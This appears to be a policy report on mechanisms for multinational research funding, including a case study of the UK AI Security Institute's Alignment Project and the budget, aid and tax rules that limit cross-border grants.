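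These percentages come from a simulation that redistributed the money according to the ranking and assumed that firms would respond as the economists had estimated. The estimated saving per job from a common pot also changed between versions. It was 23 per cent in Czarnitzki and Hünermund's early slides, *Estimating the Local Average Treatment Effect of R&D Subsidies*, and 27 per cent in their 2016 working paper, while 53 per cent more jobs for the same money would mean a saving of about 35 per cent. The common pot does better in all three versions, but the size of its advantage is uncertain.

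The simulation also keeps the total budget fixed, but governments that expect to pay for foreign firms might contribute less. Separate pots exist largely to prevent that, and about 80 per cent of European joint programmes used them, according to a 2012 figure cited by Hünermund and Licht. Eurostars paid companies to develop products, so its results may not carry over to basic research, where a panel's ranking may be worse at predicting what a project will achieve. The study compares the effect of a grant on a firm with that of no grant from the programme, so it can't show whether international projects did better than national ones would have.

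Putting only part of the budget in a common pot may achieve most of the savings of a full common pot. The early slides included a simulation in which half of the Eurostars budget went to the best projects regardless of country, while countries kept control of the other half in separate pots. Each new job cost €42,746, compared with €54,679 under fully separate pots and €41,847 under a full common pot, so the split achieved more than 90 per cent of the saving.

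### A shared top-up

The EU has used a similar compromise for years. Under its ERA-NET Cofund scheme, national funders held joint calls with separate pots, and the EU added up to a third of the total budget. Co-funded partnerships replaced the scheme under Horizon Europe and work similarly.

How the funders divide the top-up matters as much as its size. In the example, if they shared the extra 1 million in proportion to what each country paid in, A would get 0.5 million and B and C would get 0.25 million each. B would then have enough for two and a half teams, so it could fund only two. The same three projects would go ahead as before, and 2 million would be left over. If the funders shared only half of the top-up in proportion and reserved the rest for filling gaps, B could pay for a third team and project 3 would go ahead. If they reserved the whole top-up, all five projects would go ahead.

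For this reason, ERA-LEARN's *Mixed funding mode* recommends that funders not insist on equal shares. It suggests a flexible range of about 40 to 75 per cent, apparently for the part held in reserve, and letting a steering board change the figure once the ranking is known.

The reserve gives B an incentive to contribute less. If B paid in only 0.5 million and drew the whole 1 million top-up, its teams would still receive 1.5 million, and four of the five projects would go ahead. B would save 0.5 million and lose one project. ERA-LEARN therefore wants funders to make all reasonable efforts to find more money at home before they draw on the reserve, but a funder can claim to have done this whether or not it has.

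A top-up changes little for applicants. A project normally needs at least three partners from three countries, and each must follow its own country's rules, according to *ERA-Nets and JPIs*, TU Dresden's guide for its researchers. The calls are also slow. ERA-LEARN's *Overview joint calls* lists a call from Water4All, a partnership on water research, that opened in September 2024 and had its last application deadline at the end of April 2025. Applicants waited more than seven months before the panel could begin its final assessment.

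### Lead agency

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) and UK Research and Innovation (UKRI) have used a lead agency arrangement in several fields. An American team and a British team submit a joint proposal to one of the two agencies, which reviews it in its usual way. If that agency approves the proposal, the other accepts the decision, provided it has the money. Each agency then funds the team from its own country.

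The main benefit of a lead agency is that a joint project has to pass only one review. If two funders each supported 20 per cent of proposals and judged independently, a project that needed approval from both would have a 4 per cent chance. Two panels often agree, so the real figure would be higher, but still well below the 20 per cent chance of a purely national project. With a lead agency, the joint project has roughly the same chance as a national one.

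A country's budget can still run out under a lead agency agreement. If A's funder reviewed the three A and B projects in the example, B's 1 million would still run out after the second. But funders with these agreements often pay for joint projects from their ordinary budgets instead of a special pot, so B could fund the third by supporting one fewer domestic project. The two funders also don't need a new organisation or a shared account.

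Bilateral agreements become harder to manage as more countries join, because each pair needs its own. Each funder must also trust the other's reviewers to decide how its money is spent. This is easier between two large funders with similar standards than between a funder with hundreds of expert reviewers and one with five.

### Joining another bloc's programme

A country can also pay to take part in an existing programme. Horizon Europe is a common pot for the EU's members, but countries outside the EU can associate with it, as the United Kingdom has done since 2024. British researchers compete on much the same terms as researchers in EU countries. The UK pays a contribution based mainly on the size of its economy relative to the EU's, plus a participation fee, before anyone knows how much its researchers will win.

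Both sides wanted protection against a large gap between what the UK pays in and what its researchers win. If British researchers win far less, an automatic correction reduces the UK's bill. The terms also provide for the UK to pay more if they win much more.

Suppose countries B and C run a common programme and A pays 2 million to join. A's teams win 1.5 million in grants, 0.5 million less than A paid. If the agreement makes A bear a shortfall of up to 10 per cent of its contribution, or 0.2 million, A gets the other 0.3 million back. Refunding it immediately would cut the programme's budget from 4 million to 3.7 million, too little for its fourth project, so it makes sense to deduct the refund from A's later payments. If B were the country that joined from outside, it would have paid 1 million and won 2 million in grants, and a correction in the other direction would make it pay more.

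Unlike separate pots, a correction like this removes some of the finance ministry's objection without changing the ranking. But the associated country is paying for a programme that others designed. It can send observers to the committees that set priorities, but it can't vote. The amount it gets back also doesn't show whether association improved its research, because a country could recover every euro it paid and still have produced the same work with a national fund.

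### An endowment

The US-Israel Binational Science Foundation began in 1972. The two governments contributed equally to an endowment, which reached $100 million, and its income pays for joint projects by American and Israeli scientists. Neither legislature has to approve that income every year, so a budget dispute in one country doesn't stop the grants.

This security requires a very large first payment. To spend 4 million a year for ever from investments earning 4 per cent, A, B and C would need an endowment of 100 million, or 25 years' worth of grants. With inflation at 2 per cent, they would have to reinvest half of the income to preserve the endowment's value, and could spend only 2 million a year. Few governments would tie up that much for a new field whose needs may be quite different in ten years.

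The foundation also funds research beyond what its endowment covers. It has a separate programme with the NSF that works as a lead agency arrangement, though it isn't called one. The NSF reviews joint proposals and pays the American scientists, while the foundation pays the Israeli scientists with extra money from Israel's government.

### The best form for a small, fast-moving field

Separate pots with a shared top-up are probably the best choice for a small field. Separate pots alone work worst in such a field, because each call supports few projects and one country may have many of the specialists. Belmont Forum calls supported an average of about nine projects, and in a call that size one empty national budget can block several of the best proposals. A common pot would solve this, but only for governments that can legally pay foreign researchers and will accept a poor return in some years.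 A top-up lets the other governments take part under their existing rules.

An outside body has to supply the reserve and be free to spend it in any country. The EU does this for its own partnerships. In alignment research, a charity or one unusually flexible government could supply the reserve, and the Alignment Project already has charities as backers. The reserve in the example was a quarter of the national budgets. The Commission's money made up a quarter of the Eurostars total, and Hünermund and Licht report that using that money as a common pot would have avoided much of the extra cost of separate pots.

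None of these forms is fast by itself. HFSP's common pot takes over a year, and joint calls with a top-up aren't much quicker, mostly because they collect proposals once a year and review them in two stages. A small fund could accept short proposals throughout the year and keep part of its reserve for work that becomes urgent between meetings. Two funders that want to start immediately could begin with a lead agency agreement, since each can use the budget and reviewers it already has. They could add a reserve when a third country joins.

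The funders should also limit how much of the reserve one country's teams can draw, for example to half of what that country paid in. B's teams could then draw 0.5 million, and all five projects except the fourth-ranked one would go ahead. B could still get that project funded by paying in another third of a million, which would raise both its own budget and its limit.

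## Funds for alignment research backed by several governments

The Alignment Project is the main example of several governments jointly funding alignment research. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) launched it on 30 July 2025 with over £15 million, and it had £27 million by February 2026. Applicants submit one form to a single fund by one deadline, but the backers keep considerable separate control over their money.

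### How the fund grew

According to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*, the fund offered grants of up to £1 million, up to £5 million of cloud computing credits from Amazon Web Services (AWS), and venture capital for companies. It is unclear whether the £15 million included the credits. New backers could contribute grants, compute or investment, so a government or company could join without sending money to the UK government.

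The fund now has sixteen backers. Six are public or publicly supported bodies: AISI itself, two other British research funders, the Australian and Canadian AI safety institutes, and the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), through which Canada pays its contribution. Four are companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and AWS), and six are charities and investors. Australia, OpenAI and Microsoft joined in February 2026. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports £12 million in new money, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. Neither the United States nor any EU government is a backer.

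Even the original £15 million was a lot for this field. Open Philanthropy, the largest charitable funder of such work, had funded about $12 million of technical alignment and oversight projects the year before, according to *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* in Transformer, which Open Philanthropy also funds. But the same article noted that the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), one of the fund's backers, had a £59 million programme of its own, Safeguarded AI, which was larger than the coalition's entire fund.

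AISI first asked applicants for a short expression of interest, with at most 500 words on the problem they wanted to solve. It planned to choose a shortlist within a week of the 10 September deadline. Each shortlisted team then had about four weeks to write a full proposal with help from a "research sponsor" at AISI. Sponsors didn't sit on the panel that judged the proposals, so they couldn't argue for ones they had helped to write. In *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, UK AISI promised decisions by 19 November, less than four months after the launch. It announced the grants three months after that date, but the whole process took under seven months, about half as long as the Human Frontier Science Program takes to award a grant.

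The fund received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101, and 60 won grants, about 7 per cent of those who applied. Geoffrey Irving, then AISI's chief scientist, wrote that about 100 of the applications were very promising and that the fund was £13–17 million short. By February it had raised £12 million, close to the lower figure. Irving was appealing for donors and so had reason to emphasise the gap, but his post suggests that the field had more good projects than money to fund them.

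The grant winners work in eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Only three national governments contribute to the fund, so the governments of at least five of these countries paid nothing. One is the United States, where the winners include economists at Yale and MIT and a team at Stanford. This distribution makes sense for a fund whose published results anyone can use, though a government that wanted its money back in grants would object. The projects draw on mathematics, learning theory, economics, cognitive science and other fields.

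### Who pays whom

The backers share an application process but don't pool all their money. In Canada, for example, CIFAR offered up to C$1 million "specifically to support cutting-edge Canadian research" (Davidson, 2025, *Calls open for global AI alignment research initiative*). Four Canadian projects then received C$165,000 each for one year under the research programme that CIFAR runs for the Canadian AI Safety Institute (Brooks, 2026, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*). Two of the winners work with Amii, an AI research institute in Alberta, which also names CIFAR's programme as the source of their money (Amii, 2026).

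The four grants cost C$660,000 in the first year. CIFAR may extend them for a second, but the promised C$1 million would cover only two extensions, because extending all four would bring the total to C$1.32 million. The grants are also small by the fund's standards. Each is worth C$165,000 a year, or about £90,000 at the exchange rate the Government of Canada (2025) used when it announced the contribution. If the backers divided £27 million equally among 60 projects, each would get £450,000.

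Canada spends its contribution only at home, but Canadian teams can also win money from backers abroad. LawZero, a Montreal non-profit founded by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, is among the fund's grantees but not among CIFAR's four projects, so another backer is presumably paying for it.

The fund's rules also let the other backers make their own decisions. Each may score proposals by its own criteria and issue its own funding agreement, according to UK AISI's *How to apply*. Only some of them accept applications from companies. The recommended length of a project varies with the funder. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) gives four to six months for projects that AISI funds directly and six to 24 months for the Alignment Project in general. These differences suggest that the backers do not keep all the money in one account.

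| Source of support | Known amount | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | no separate figure | host organisations worldwide |
| Canada, through CIFAR | up to C$1 million (about £550,000) | Canadian teams |
| OpenAI | $7.5 million (about £5.6 million) | projects that had already passed expert review |
| AWS | up to £5 million in credits | grantees that need cloud computing |
| Venture investors | no separate figure | companies, in exchange for shares |

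The £27 million is a total of separate pledges, and each backer's rules limit how it can spend its share. In practice this comes close to separate national funds with a shared top-up, which is probably the best form for a small field. Canada pays for its own teams, and backers that can fund anyone can support good projects that Canada can't afford, though the published rules don't require them to. A start-up could pass the review and still get nothing if the backers with money left don't accept companies.

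### Terms for foreign teams

AISI has become more open to foreign applicants. Its earlier *Systemic AI Safety Fast Grants* (2024) were for people based in the UK, who could include foreign collaborators. The Alignment Project accepts host organisations anywhere, subject to financial and legal checks. A university qualifies if it is eligible for money from its own country's main research funder, such as the National Science Foundation in the United States, so AISI doesn't have to decide for itself what counts as a university in 42 countries. Researchers without an employer can also apply, and AISI usually pairs them with an organisation that can manage the grant.

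The grant covers all eligible costs, so a foreign university doesn't have to find matched funding at home. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Cost Guidance* lets a host claim overheads (shared expenses such as offices and administration) equal to 20 per cent of its labour costs without further documents. A team with £300,000 of salaries could add £60,000. A host with higher overheads, as many American universities have, can submit its own calculation for AISI to review.

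Foreign hosts also take on some exchange-rate risk. They must convert their budgets into pounds at the rate on the day they apply, and AISI pays in pounds, normally monthly and after the work is done. Suppose an American university applies for £500,000 when the pound is worth $1.30, to cover costs of $650,000. If the pound falls to $1.17 before any payment arrives, the grant is worth $585,000 and the university is $65,000 short. The university can't budget a reserve for this because the rules exclude contingency costs.

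Grantees own any intellectual property they create, but they must give the Alignment Project a free, worldwide licence to use it and sub-license it to others. This lets the public backers use a method without paying for it twice. As worded, the clause might also allow the Project to pass the rights to its company backers, though the grantee could still license the work to anyone else. Publication rules vary by funder. Investors in a start-up may want to keep commercial information private, and AISI tells applicants to check with their funder before they release results.

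The computing credits are useful for experiments on existing models but much less so for training new ones. If AWS charged $3 an hour for an H100, its £5 million in credits would cover about 2.2 million hours. Divided equally among 60 projects, that would let each run eight chips for around six months. A pure mathematics project may need none of this, so others could get more. According to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*, grantees can also receive API credits, which let them query a company's model over the internet. These credits don't give access to the model's weights.

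### The second round that did not open

In February 2026, AISI and the British government said that a second round would open that summer. But by August, according to the project's website, applications were closed and AISI was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", though it expected to run other academic grant programmes. The website gave no reason.

A lack of money may be part of the explanation. The fund had awarded its whole £27 million in the first round, so a second round would have needed new pledges from its backers. Canada had little of its C$1 million left. The British government announced another £120 million for AISI ahead of the October budget, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. But that came months after the website changed, and AISI also does other work, such as testing advanced models before release, so the money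 may not lead to more grants.

AISI also lost researchers from its Alignment Team, including Irving, who helped found a non-profit called Resolution in June 2026. That team had run the Alignment Project, according to the announcement, *Resolution (fka Sequent)*. The timing makes the researchers' departure a plausible cause of the change, but neither organisation has publicly connected the two. AISI may also have independently decided that it preferred smaller schemes. It had already offered grants of £50,000 to £200,000 to researchers around the world through its *AISI Challenge Fund*.

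Whatever the cause, the change shows how much the coalition relies on one member. AISI wrote the research agenda, received the applications, organised the review and helped applicants with their proposals. The Human Frontier Science Program and the Belmont Forum have secretariats that can prepare the next call when a member government loses staff or interest. The Alignment Project saved the cost of a secretariat, but the other fifteen backers had no shared office that could take over from AISI.

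It is too early to judge the research. Many of the projects were meant to run for up to two years, and the Canadian grants, announced in February 2026, run for one year before any extension. The number and range of applications show that researchers from other fields were interested in the money. It is not yet clear whether those researchers will stay in alignment once their grants end, and there is a real danger that they will leave if no second round follows.

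### Money from AI companies

OpenAI's £5.6 million is about a fifth of the fund and about ten times Canada's contribution. It pays for roughly twelve grants at the average of £450,000 per project. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* argues that the company's own staff are best placed to do research that requires frontier models and a lot of compute, while outsiders are often better placed to explore theories that don't fit a company's plans. If so, companies have a good reason to fund research they wouldn't do themselves.

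Supporters can also argue that it seems fair for the companies to share the cost of alignment research, because they create much of the risk it is meant to reduce. If the fund refused their money, fewer teams would get grants unless taxpayers paid more.

A donor could steer the research towards questions that suit its business. A company might rather fund research that makes its current products more reliable than research that could show its next model is too dangerous to release. Even if the company never openly rejects anything, researchers who hope for another grant or a job may avoid embarrassing it without anyone asking them to.

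OpenAI says its grant doesn't influence selection and only allows more of the reviewed projects to be funded. The timing supports this, since OpenAI announced the grant after experts had reviewed the applications. Renaissance Philanthropy, a charity that also backs the fund, is helping to administer the grant. However, the fund's general rules let any backer score proposals by its own criteria, so other companies could still influence selection, as could OpenAI after this first round.

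The advisory board, which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) expects to guide the fund's direction and research focus, also has company links. Its members include Zico Kolter, who sits on OpenAI's board, and Sydney Levine, a researcher at Google DeepMind. Most of the others come from universities, and the board doesn't make the funding decisions. Academic advisers can have conflicts of interest too. Bengio is on the board, and LawZero, which he founded, won a grant. AISI's rules require it to consider conflicts, starting with the quality review of the first applications. The field has so few experts that banning everyone connected to an applicant would exclude many of the best advisers.

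AISI's own interests may have shaped the agenda more than any company's. *The Alignment Project by UK AISI* explains that some subjects get more detail because AISI's teams or their collaborators had already worked on them. For example, many of the agenda's questions are about debate, a method in which AI systems argue against each other so that a person can judge their answers more easily. The agenda also invites proposals on other subjects and recommends lists of problems by Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the non-profit Redwood Research. A government that joins such a fund should still expect the fund's priorities to resemble those of the institute that runs it.

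A harder conflict arises because AISI also tests the companies' models. An institute that needs a company's money to keep a popular programme going has a reason to be gentle when reporting on that company's products. The grants are separate from AISI's testing budget, which reduces the danger, and £5.6 million is small beside the £120 million the British government has since promised. A smaller country's institute that relied on one company for a fifth of its grants might find it harder to stay independent. Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026) reported the donations amid wider questions about digital sovereignty, meaning a country's control over the technology it relies on.

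Access to models is harder to protect than cash. Once a company has paid its grant to an intermediary, it can't easily take the money back because it dislikes a result, but it can stop providing query credits or retire the model a researcher is studying. A fund could ask companies to guarantee access for the whole length of a project, whatever the findings. It could also require several years of funding in advance and publish which backer pays for which project, so outsiders could check whether company money goes mainly to research that companies like.

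With these protections, company money is probably worth accepting. There is little evidence that it distorted the choice of projects in the first round, and about a dozen of them might have gone unfunded without OpenAI's grant. Depending on such donations is the greater danger, because a company that can decide whether there will be a next round can influence the fund without a vote on the panel.

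### Other money that crosses borders

A government can also pay foreign researchers without forming a coalition. AISI's Challenge Fund did so with British money, and ARIA will cover employer taxes and social security contributions for non-UK applicants. This is quicker to arrange than a joint fund because only one government has to agree, and it keeps control of the agenda. But it raises no money from anyone else, and the country's taxpayers may wonder why they are paying for laboratories abroad.

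Several governments can announce a joint funding total while each runs its own programme. In November 2024, members of an international network of government AI safety institutes, together with private charities, promised more than $11 million for research on the risks of synthetic content, such as fake images and recordings made with AI. South Korea and Australia promised to spend their shares through their own research programmes. The American share was to come through USAID, the foreign aid agency that the US government dismantled the following year. The network had no shared account or joint call for proposals, so the other members had no ready way to replace that money or redirect it to the best projects.

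Horizon Europe offers a more stable route, because the EU and the associated countries have already agreed how to pay for it. Canada is associated only with the part of the programme that funds work on broad social and industrial challenges, where the EU usually sets the subject of each call. A Canadian alignment team therefore has to wait for a suitable call or fit its project to a broader call on trustworthy AI.

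All these public schemes are now small beside private giving. In July 2026 Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, committed $160 million to Resolution, according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026). That is more than four times the funding of the whole Alignment Project. Of the total, $108 million is firm and $52 million depends on how well Resolution recruits and how much compute it needs, according to *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. Resolution plans to pass a small part of the money to other researchers and use the rest itself, and it hopes to have 40 to 80 staff within two years. Governments that can't match that sum could still fund work that the grant leaves out, particularly by small university teams whose ideas differ from Resolution's.

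## Budget rules that stop money crossing borders

A research ministry may want to join a foreign or shared fund and have enough money to do so, but not be allowed to pay into it. Legislatures approve spending for a stated purpose and period, usually with domestic projects in mind. Many international schemes keep each country's money in a separate pot because some members couldn't legally take part otherwise.

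### Yearly budgets and longer projects

Countries build and run a shared computer over many years, but most legislatures vote money one year at a time. The United States has one of the strictest rules, the Antideficiency Act, which forbids officials to spend more than Congress has appropriated, or to commit to a payment before Congress has appropriated the money, unless another law allows it. An official who knowingly breaks the rule can be fined or imprisoned for up to two years.

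American civilian agencies can sign contracts for up to five years, but at the start they need money either for the whole contract or for its first year plus the cost of ending it early. If an agency wants to buy access time for $20 million a year over five years, and the operator would charge $30 million for an early exit, the agency needs $50 million in the first year. If Congress then doesn't fund the second year, the operator receives the exit fee but loses the $80 million it expected from the remaining four years.

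International agreements usually get round the Act with a clause that makes American payments subject to the availability of appropriations. The condition makes the promise legal but leaves the partners with the risk of not being paid, as the other members of the fusion project ITER have found. Research grants can be safer, because NSF, the American research funder, can set aside the full cost when it makes the award. It also makes "continuing grants", which it pays in instalments as long as it has the money.

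Even an appropriation doesn't guarantee payment. In August 2025 President Trump asked Congress to cancel $4.9 billion it had approved for foreign aid and international organisations. He asked so late in the financial year that the money would expire before Congress had to answer. Congress's auditors consider this method illegal, but in September the Supreme Court let the government withhold about $4 billion while a lawsuit over the money continued.

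British departments also need Parliament to approve their spending every year, although spending reviews give them longer plans. The 2025 review set day-to-day budgets up to 2028–29 and capital budgets, which include most research, up to 2029–30. A department can promise money beyond those dates, usually with the Treasury's consent, but it doesn't know what its budget will be. If Britain joined a project in 2027 to run a computer for six years, the project would outlast the current plans by about three years.

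The EU separates permission to promise money from permission to pay it, so an EU body can sign a contract in 2027 and pay for it over the following several years. But the promise has to fit within a seven-year budget, and the current one ends in 2027, so the gigafactories' second phase can't yet count on EU money. Germany and France make a similar distinction in their budgets, so their parliaments can authorise a ministry to sign contracts now for spending in later years.

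A government can need room in its budget for a commitment long before it has to pay anything. States that support a gigafactory will mostly start paying only in 2028, according to Antena 3's *UE este gata să investească miliarde de euro pentru gigafabrici AI*, a Romanian article based on Politico's reporting. But the Dutch government wrote in March 2026 that its current budget had no room for the financial obligations, and that it didn't want to reserve a large sum for gigafactories that might never exist. The Netherlands was one of nine member states that pledged nothing, while the other eighteen pledged a total of about €3 billion. Some governments had already allocated money to smaller AI computing projects and preferred to concentrate on those.

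KI Bundesverband and other European AI associations had warned of this problem when they wrote to EuroHPC in March 2026. They pointed out that several countries had already adopted their 2026 budgets, and asked for payments to follow construction or commercial progress. The tender largely met this request, since public buyers pay only once a facility works, but the Dutch objected to the reservation itself.

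### Limits on who can pay and who can receive

American agencies can have as much difficulty accepting a partner's money as sending their own. Congress controls an agency's size through its appropriation, so the agency normally can't supplement that appropriation with outside money. A separate law requires officials to turn over most money they receive to the Treasury. If Belmark, the imaginary country with many AI researchers, sent $10 million to an American agency for a joint call, the agency might have to give it all to the Treasury instead of spending it on research. Congress has made exceptions for some agencies. NSF, for example, may accept donations that further its general purposes.

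NSF also seldom pays foreign organisations. Under its 2024 proposal guide, it normally funds only the American side of a joint project, unless the foreign organisation offers something special, such as a unique facility or data that American researchers can't get elsewhere. Lead agency agreements therefore suit NSF well, because they require no payments abroad.

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the country's main funder of medical research, long used a more flexible arrangement in which an American university received a grant and passed part of it to a foreign partner through a subaward. On 1 May 2025 NIH stopped making awards that included foreign subawards until it had a new system. NIH (2025) promised not to revise ongoing awards retroactively "at this time", but applied the change to the yearly continuations of existing grants as well as to new ones. A foreign team in the second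 year of a five-year project could therefore lose its funding at the next continuation.

During the pause, NIH offered to renegotiate awards without the foreign partner. If the American university could do the work at home, it could keep the partner's share of the money, which left the foreign laboratory with nearly all the financial loss. If the project no longer made sense, NIH and the university could agree to end it, with provision for patient safety and animal welfare, and the American researchers lost their project too.

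NIH wanted to trace what happened to its money abroad, a reasonable aim for a public funder. Under the new system, explained in September 2025 (NIH, 2025), NIH still pays foreign teams, but only as independent subprojects of a larger application. Applicants could submit the new type of application from 25 May 2026, according to the *Washington Update* of FASEB, a federation of American biology societies. That was almost thirteen months after the pause began. NIH had introduced an interim arrangement for research on human subjects in July 2025, and it kept making grants directly to foreign institutions throughout the pause. It also exempted payments to foreign consultants and purchases of special equipment from foreign suppliers.

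The NIH case shows the risk of routing all of a joint alignment fund's money through one country's universities. Direct grants from the fund to each team mean more paperwork, but they prevent a change in one government's subaward policy from cutting off teams whose money comes from elsewhere.

Some funders also have to show that their spending benefits their own country. ARIA, the British research agency that backs the Alignment Project, must by law consider the desirability of benefiting the United Kingdom. This duty is fairly weak, and ARIA can meet it by funding foreign research that British people will use. A ministry whose spending must by law support domestic jobs or go to domestic recipients may need its legislature to change the law before it can join a common pot. Alternatively, it can fund only domestic teams and leave other members to fund foreign ones.

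A country's membership in a joint body doesn't necessarily give its ministries authority to pay into it. Slovenia joined EuroHPC in 2018, but in July 2026 its parliament passed a law making the education and science ministry responsible for the country's obligations there, including its financial contributions. The ministry needed that authority quickly because a large sum was about to expire.

### Research money labelled as aid

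A government that has no budget for foreign researchers may have one for development aid. Between 2016 and 2021 the United Kingdom ran the Global Challenges Research Fund, a £1.5 billion programme that paid for research on problems such as disease and drought in developing countries. British universities could pass money to partners in those countries. The government counted the spending as aid, so under international rules its main objective had to be the economic development and welfare of developing countries.

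The label made GCRF grants depend on the aid budget. In 2021 the government cut its aid target from 0.7 to 0.5 per cent of national income. UKRI, the British research funder that managed much of the programme, received £125 million for aid-funded research in 2021–22, which left it £120 million short of what it had already promised. UKRI asked universities to rework the budgets of projects that were already running and warned that it might have to end some of them.

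Much of the loss therefore fell on universities that had hired staff for several years, and on foreign partners that had done the same with smaller reserves. The cuts had little to do with the quality of the research. An AI programme that relied on aid could face similar cuts. Britain plans to reduce aid again, to 0.3 per cent of national income by 2027, and the closure of USAID has already removed the channel for America's share of the joint research on synthetic content.

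Aid money is also a poor fit for most alignment research. A project that tests whether AI systems work safely in African languages could qualify if it mainly benefits people in poorer countries. A mathematical study of deception in AI models probably couldn't, even if a Kenyan university carried it out. A joint fund can use both aid and non-aid money if it keeps them in separate accounts, as Britain did in the International Science Partnerships Fund, the successor to its Global Challenges Research Fund (GCRF). It should avoid relying on the aid account to pay a project's core staff.

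### Recovery money with a deadline

The EU's pandemic recovery fund encouraged governments to pay early, whereas most budget rules discourage it. Member states had until 31 August 2026 to complete the reforms and investments in their recovery plans, and until 30 September to submit their final claims, according to CDE Almería's *NextGenerationEU llega a su fecha límite de implementación* (2026). No gigafactory could be ready by then, because the call for bids had opened only a month before the August deadline.

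The amended EuroHPC regulation gets around this by letting states meet the deadline with a transfer to EuroHPC by 31 August, provided they can't take the money back. The Council of the European Union (2025) warned in a note that the normal procedure could delay the regulation's entry into force until 9 February 2026 and leave states less time to use their recovery money, so ministers made it effective the day after its publication in January.

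Greece used the route on 25 August, six days before the deadline, transferring €350 million to EuroHPC, according to InfoCom's *Γιατί η Ελλάδα βάζει 350 εκατ. ευρώ στην κούρσα των AI Gigafactories* (2026). At that point nobody had submitted a bid for a Greek gigafactory, and Greece's main power company was still considering what size of facility to propose and with which partners. Greece had pledged €200 million for a large gigafactory, so the transfer covers that and leaves €150 million. Greece can also use the money for other EuroHPC projects, including AI factories, supercomputers and quantum computers.

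The money came from parts of Greece's recovery plan that had been dropped or reduced. The Council of the European Union's *Council Implementing Decision amending the Implementing Decision of 13 July 2021* (2026) removed a suburban railway upgrade west of Athens and scaled back many other projects, including a cloud computing upgrade for the national research network that had been delayed in public procurement. Greece used the freed money for the EuroHPC contribution and several other purposes, so the total of its recovery grants and loans stayed the same.

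Slovenia, which has not joined the gigafactory procurement, planned to use the route for its ordinary EuroHPC obligations. It assigned €71.65 million to EuroHPC, €50.05 million in grants and €21.6 million in loans, according to the Government of Slovenia's *Council of the EU approves the sixth amendment* (2026). Some of the money came from tourist accommodation and medical equipment projects that it couldn't complete in time. Parliament considered the necessary law by urgent procedure because of the August deadline, according to *Vlada potrdila podpis sporazuma s podjetjem za evropsko superračunalništvo*. On 27 July the government authorised the minister to sign the agreement with EuroHPC.

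The contribution should relieve Slovenia's budget until about 2034, according to the Slovenian Ministry of Education, Science and Youth's *13th Correspondence Session*. Spread evenly over nine years, it is worth about €8 million a year. EuroHPC doesn't have to return the money, but Slovenia has to repay €21.6 million in loans to the EU even if it is dissatisfied with what EuroHPC buys.

Other states probably used the rule too, but the evidence on them is less clear. By February 2026, eight states, including Greece, Spain, Poland and Italy, had moved recovery money to other European programmes and projects to avoid losing it, according to Agence Europe's *Member States begin to transfer funds allocated under Next Generation EU* (2026). That money could have gone to many programmes other than EuroHPC.

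In most of these cases the money crosses a border only formally. If EuroHPC doesn't select the gigafactory that a state supports, the Council of the European Union's regulation requires EuroHPC to spend the state's money on that facility anyway, without an EU contribution, or on another AI or quantum investment named in the state's recovery plan. Greece therefore has little risk of paying for a gigafactory in Poland, but it may have to support a Greek project that lost the EU competition, because it can't take the money back and spend it on something else.

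Portugal also used recovery money abroad, to help upgrade the MareNostrum 5 supercomputer in Barcelona, according to *Portugal contribui para investimento da União Europeia*, from the Portuguese science foundation FCT. EuroHPC pays half of the €129 million cost, and Spain, Portugal and Türkiye share the rest. The partners agreed this in 2025, before the new rule existed. Recovery money was a one-off, so a state that used it to buy its first computer will have to pay for the replacement from its ordinary budget.

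### Currency, overheads, audits and tax

Exchange rates can change the value of a promise after a parliament has approved it. The Alignment Project leaves this risk with foreign grantees by paying in pounds. If a fund makes its grants in euros and a member promises a fixed amount in its own currency, a 10 per cent fall in that currency against the euro leaves the fund with a tenth less from that member. The member could promise euros, but it might then need a larger appropriation each time its currency fell. It could also fix the exchange rate in advance with a forward contract, but it would then have to buy the euros even if its parliament later refused the contribution.

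Different overhead rules can make the same project cost different amounts. Horizon Europe normally adds 25 per cent of a project's direct costs, while the Alignment Project's simplest option adds 20 per cent of labour costs. A team with €400,000 of salaries and €100,000 of equipment would get €125,000 for overheads from Horizon Europe and €80,000 from the Alignment Project. If the two funders each paid half of the project by their own rules, the university would get about €102,500 for overheads. A joint fund can avoid this by adopting one rate, although universities with overheads above that rate will have to cover the difference or not take part.

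Each government's auditors also want to see where its money went. Every state that funds a gigafactory has to agree its payment conditions, reporting and audit requirements with EuroHPC. The host must submit a yearly audit report and data on how users spent the EU's access time. This is manageable for Germany, which has set aside up to €1 billion, but Ireland has pledged only €10 million to a gigafactory hosted by France, and Lithuania €1 million to a Polish one. For sums that small, it makes sense to accept another auditor's work. The contract should still give each payer the right to inspect the accounts if something looks wrong.

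Value-added tax (VAT) usually applies to purchases of computing services but not to research grants. Suppose Belmark has €240 million for access time and its VAT rate is 20 per cent. If it can't recover the tax, it can buy only €200 million of computing. Under EU rules, a buyer of services from another member state normally owes the tax in its own country, so the other €40 million would return to Belmark's treasury. Its research ministry would still have a sixth less to spend on computing. International organisations and some jointly owned European research facilities are exempt, which gives governments a reason to set one up.

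### Private foundations

Charities can often act faster than ministries, but rules also restrict their grants abroad. Under American tax law, a private foundation that makes a grant to a foreign organisation must usually either obtain a qualified adviser's opinion that the organisation is equivalent to an American public charity or accept "expenditure responsibility". The second option means investigating the recipient beforehand, signing an agreement on how it will use the money, collecting reports and informing the tax authority. A foundation that does neither owes a tax of 20 per cent of the grant, and much more if it does not try to correct the failure.

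The rules are less strict for foreign governments and their agencies. A foundation can support a fund run by a foreign ministry without taking on expenditure responsibility, as long as the money is only for charitable purposes. The foundation may therefore find it easier to pay into a government's alignment fund than to support a new non-profit laboratory in the same country.

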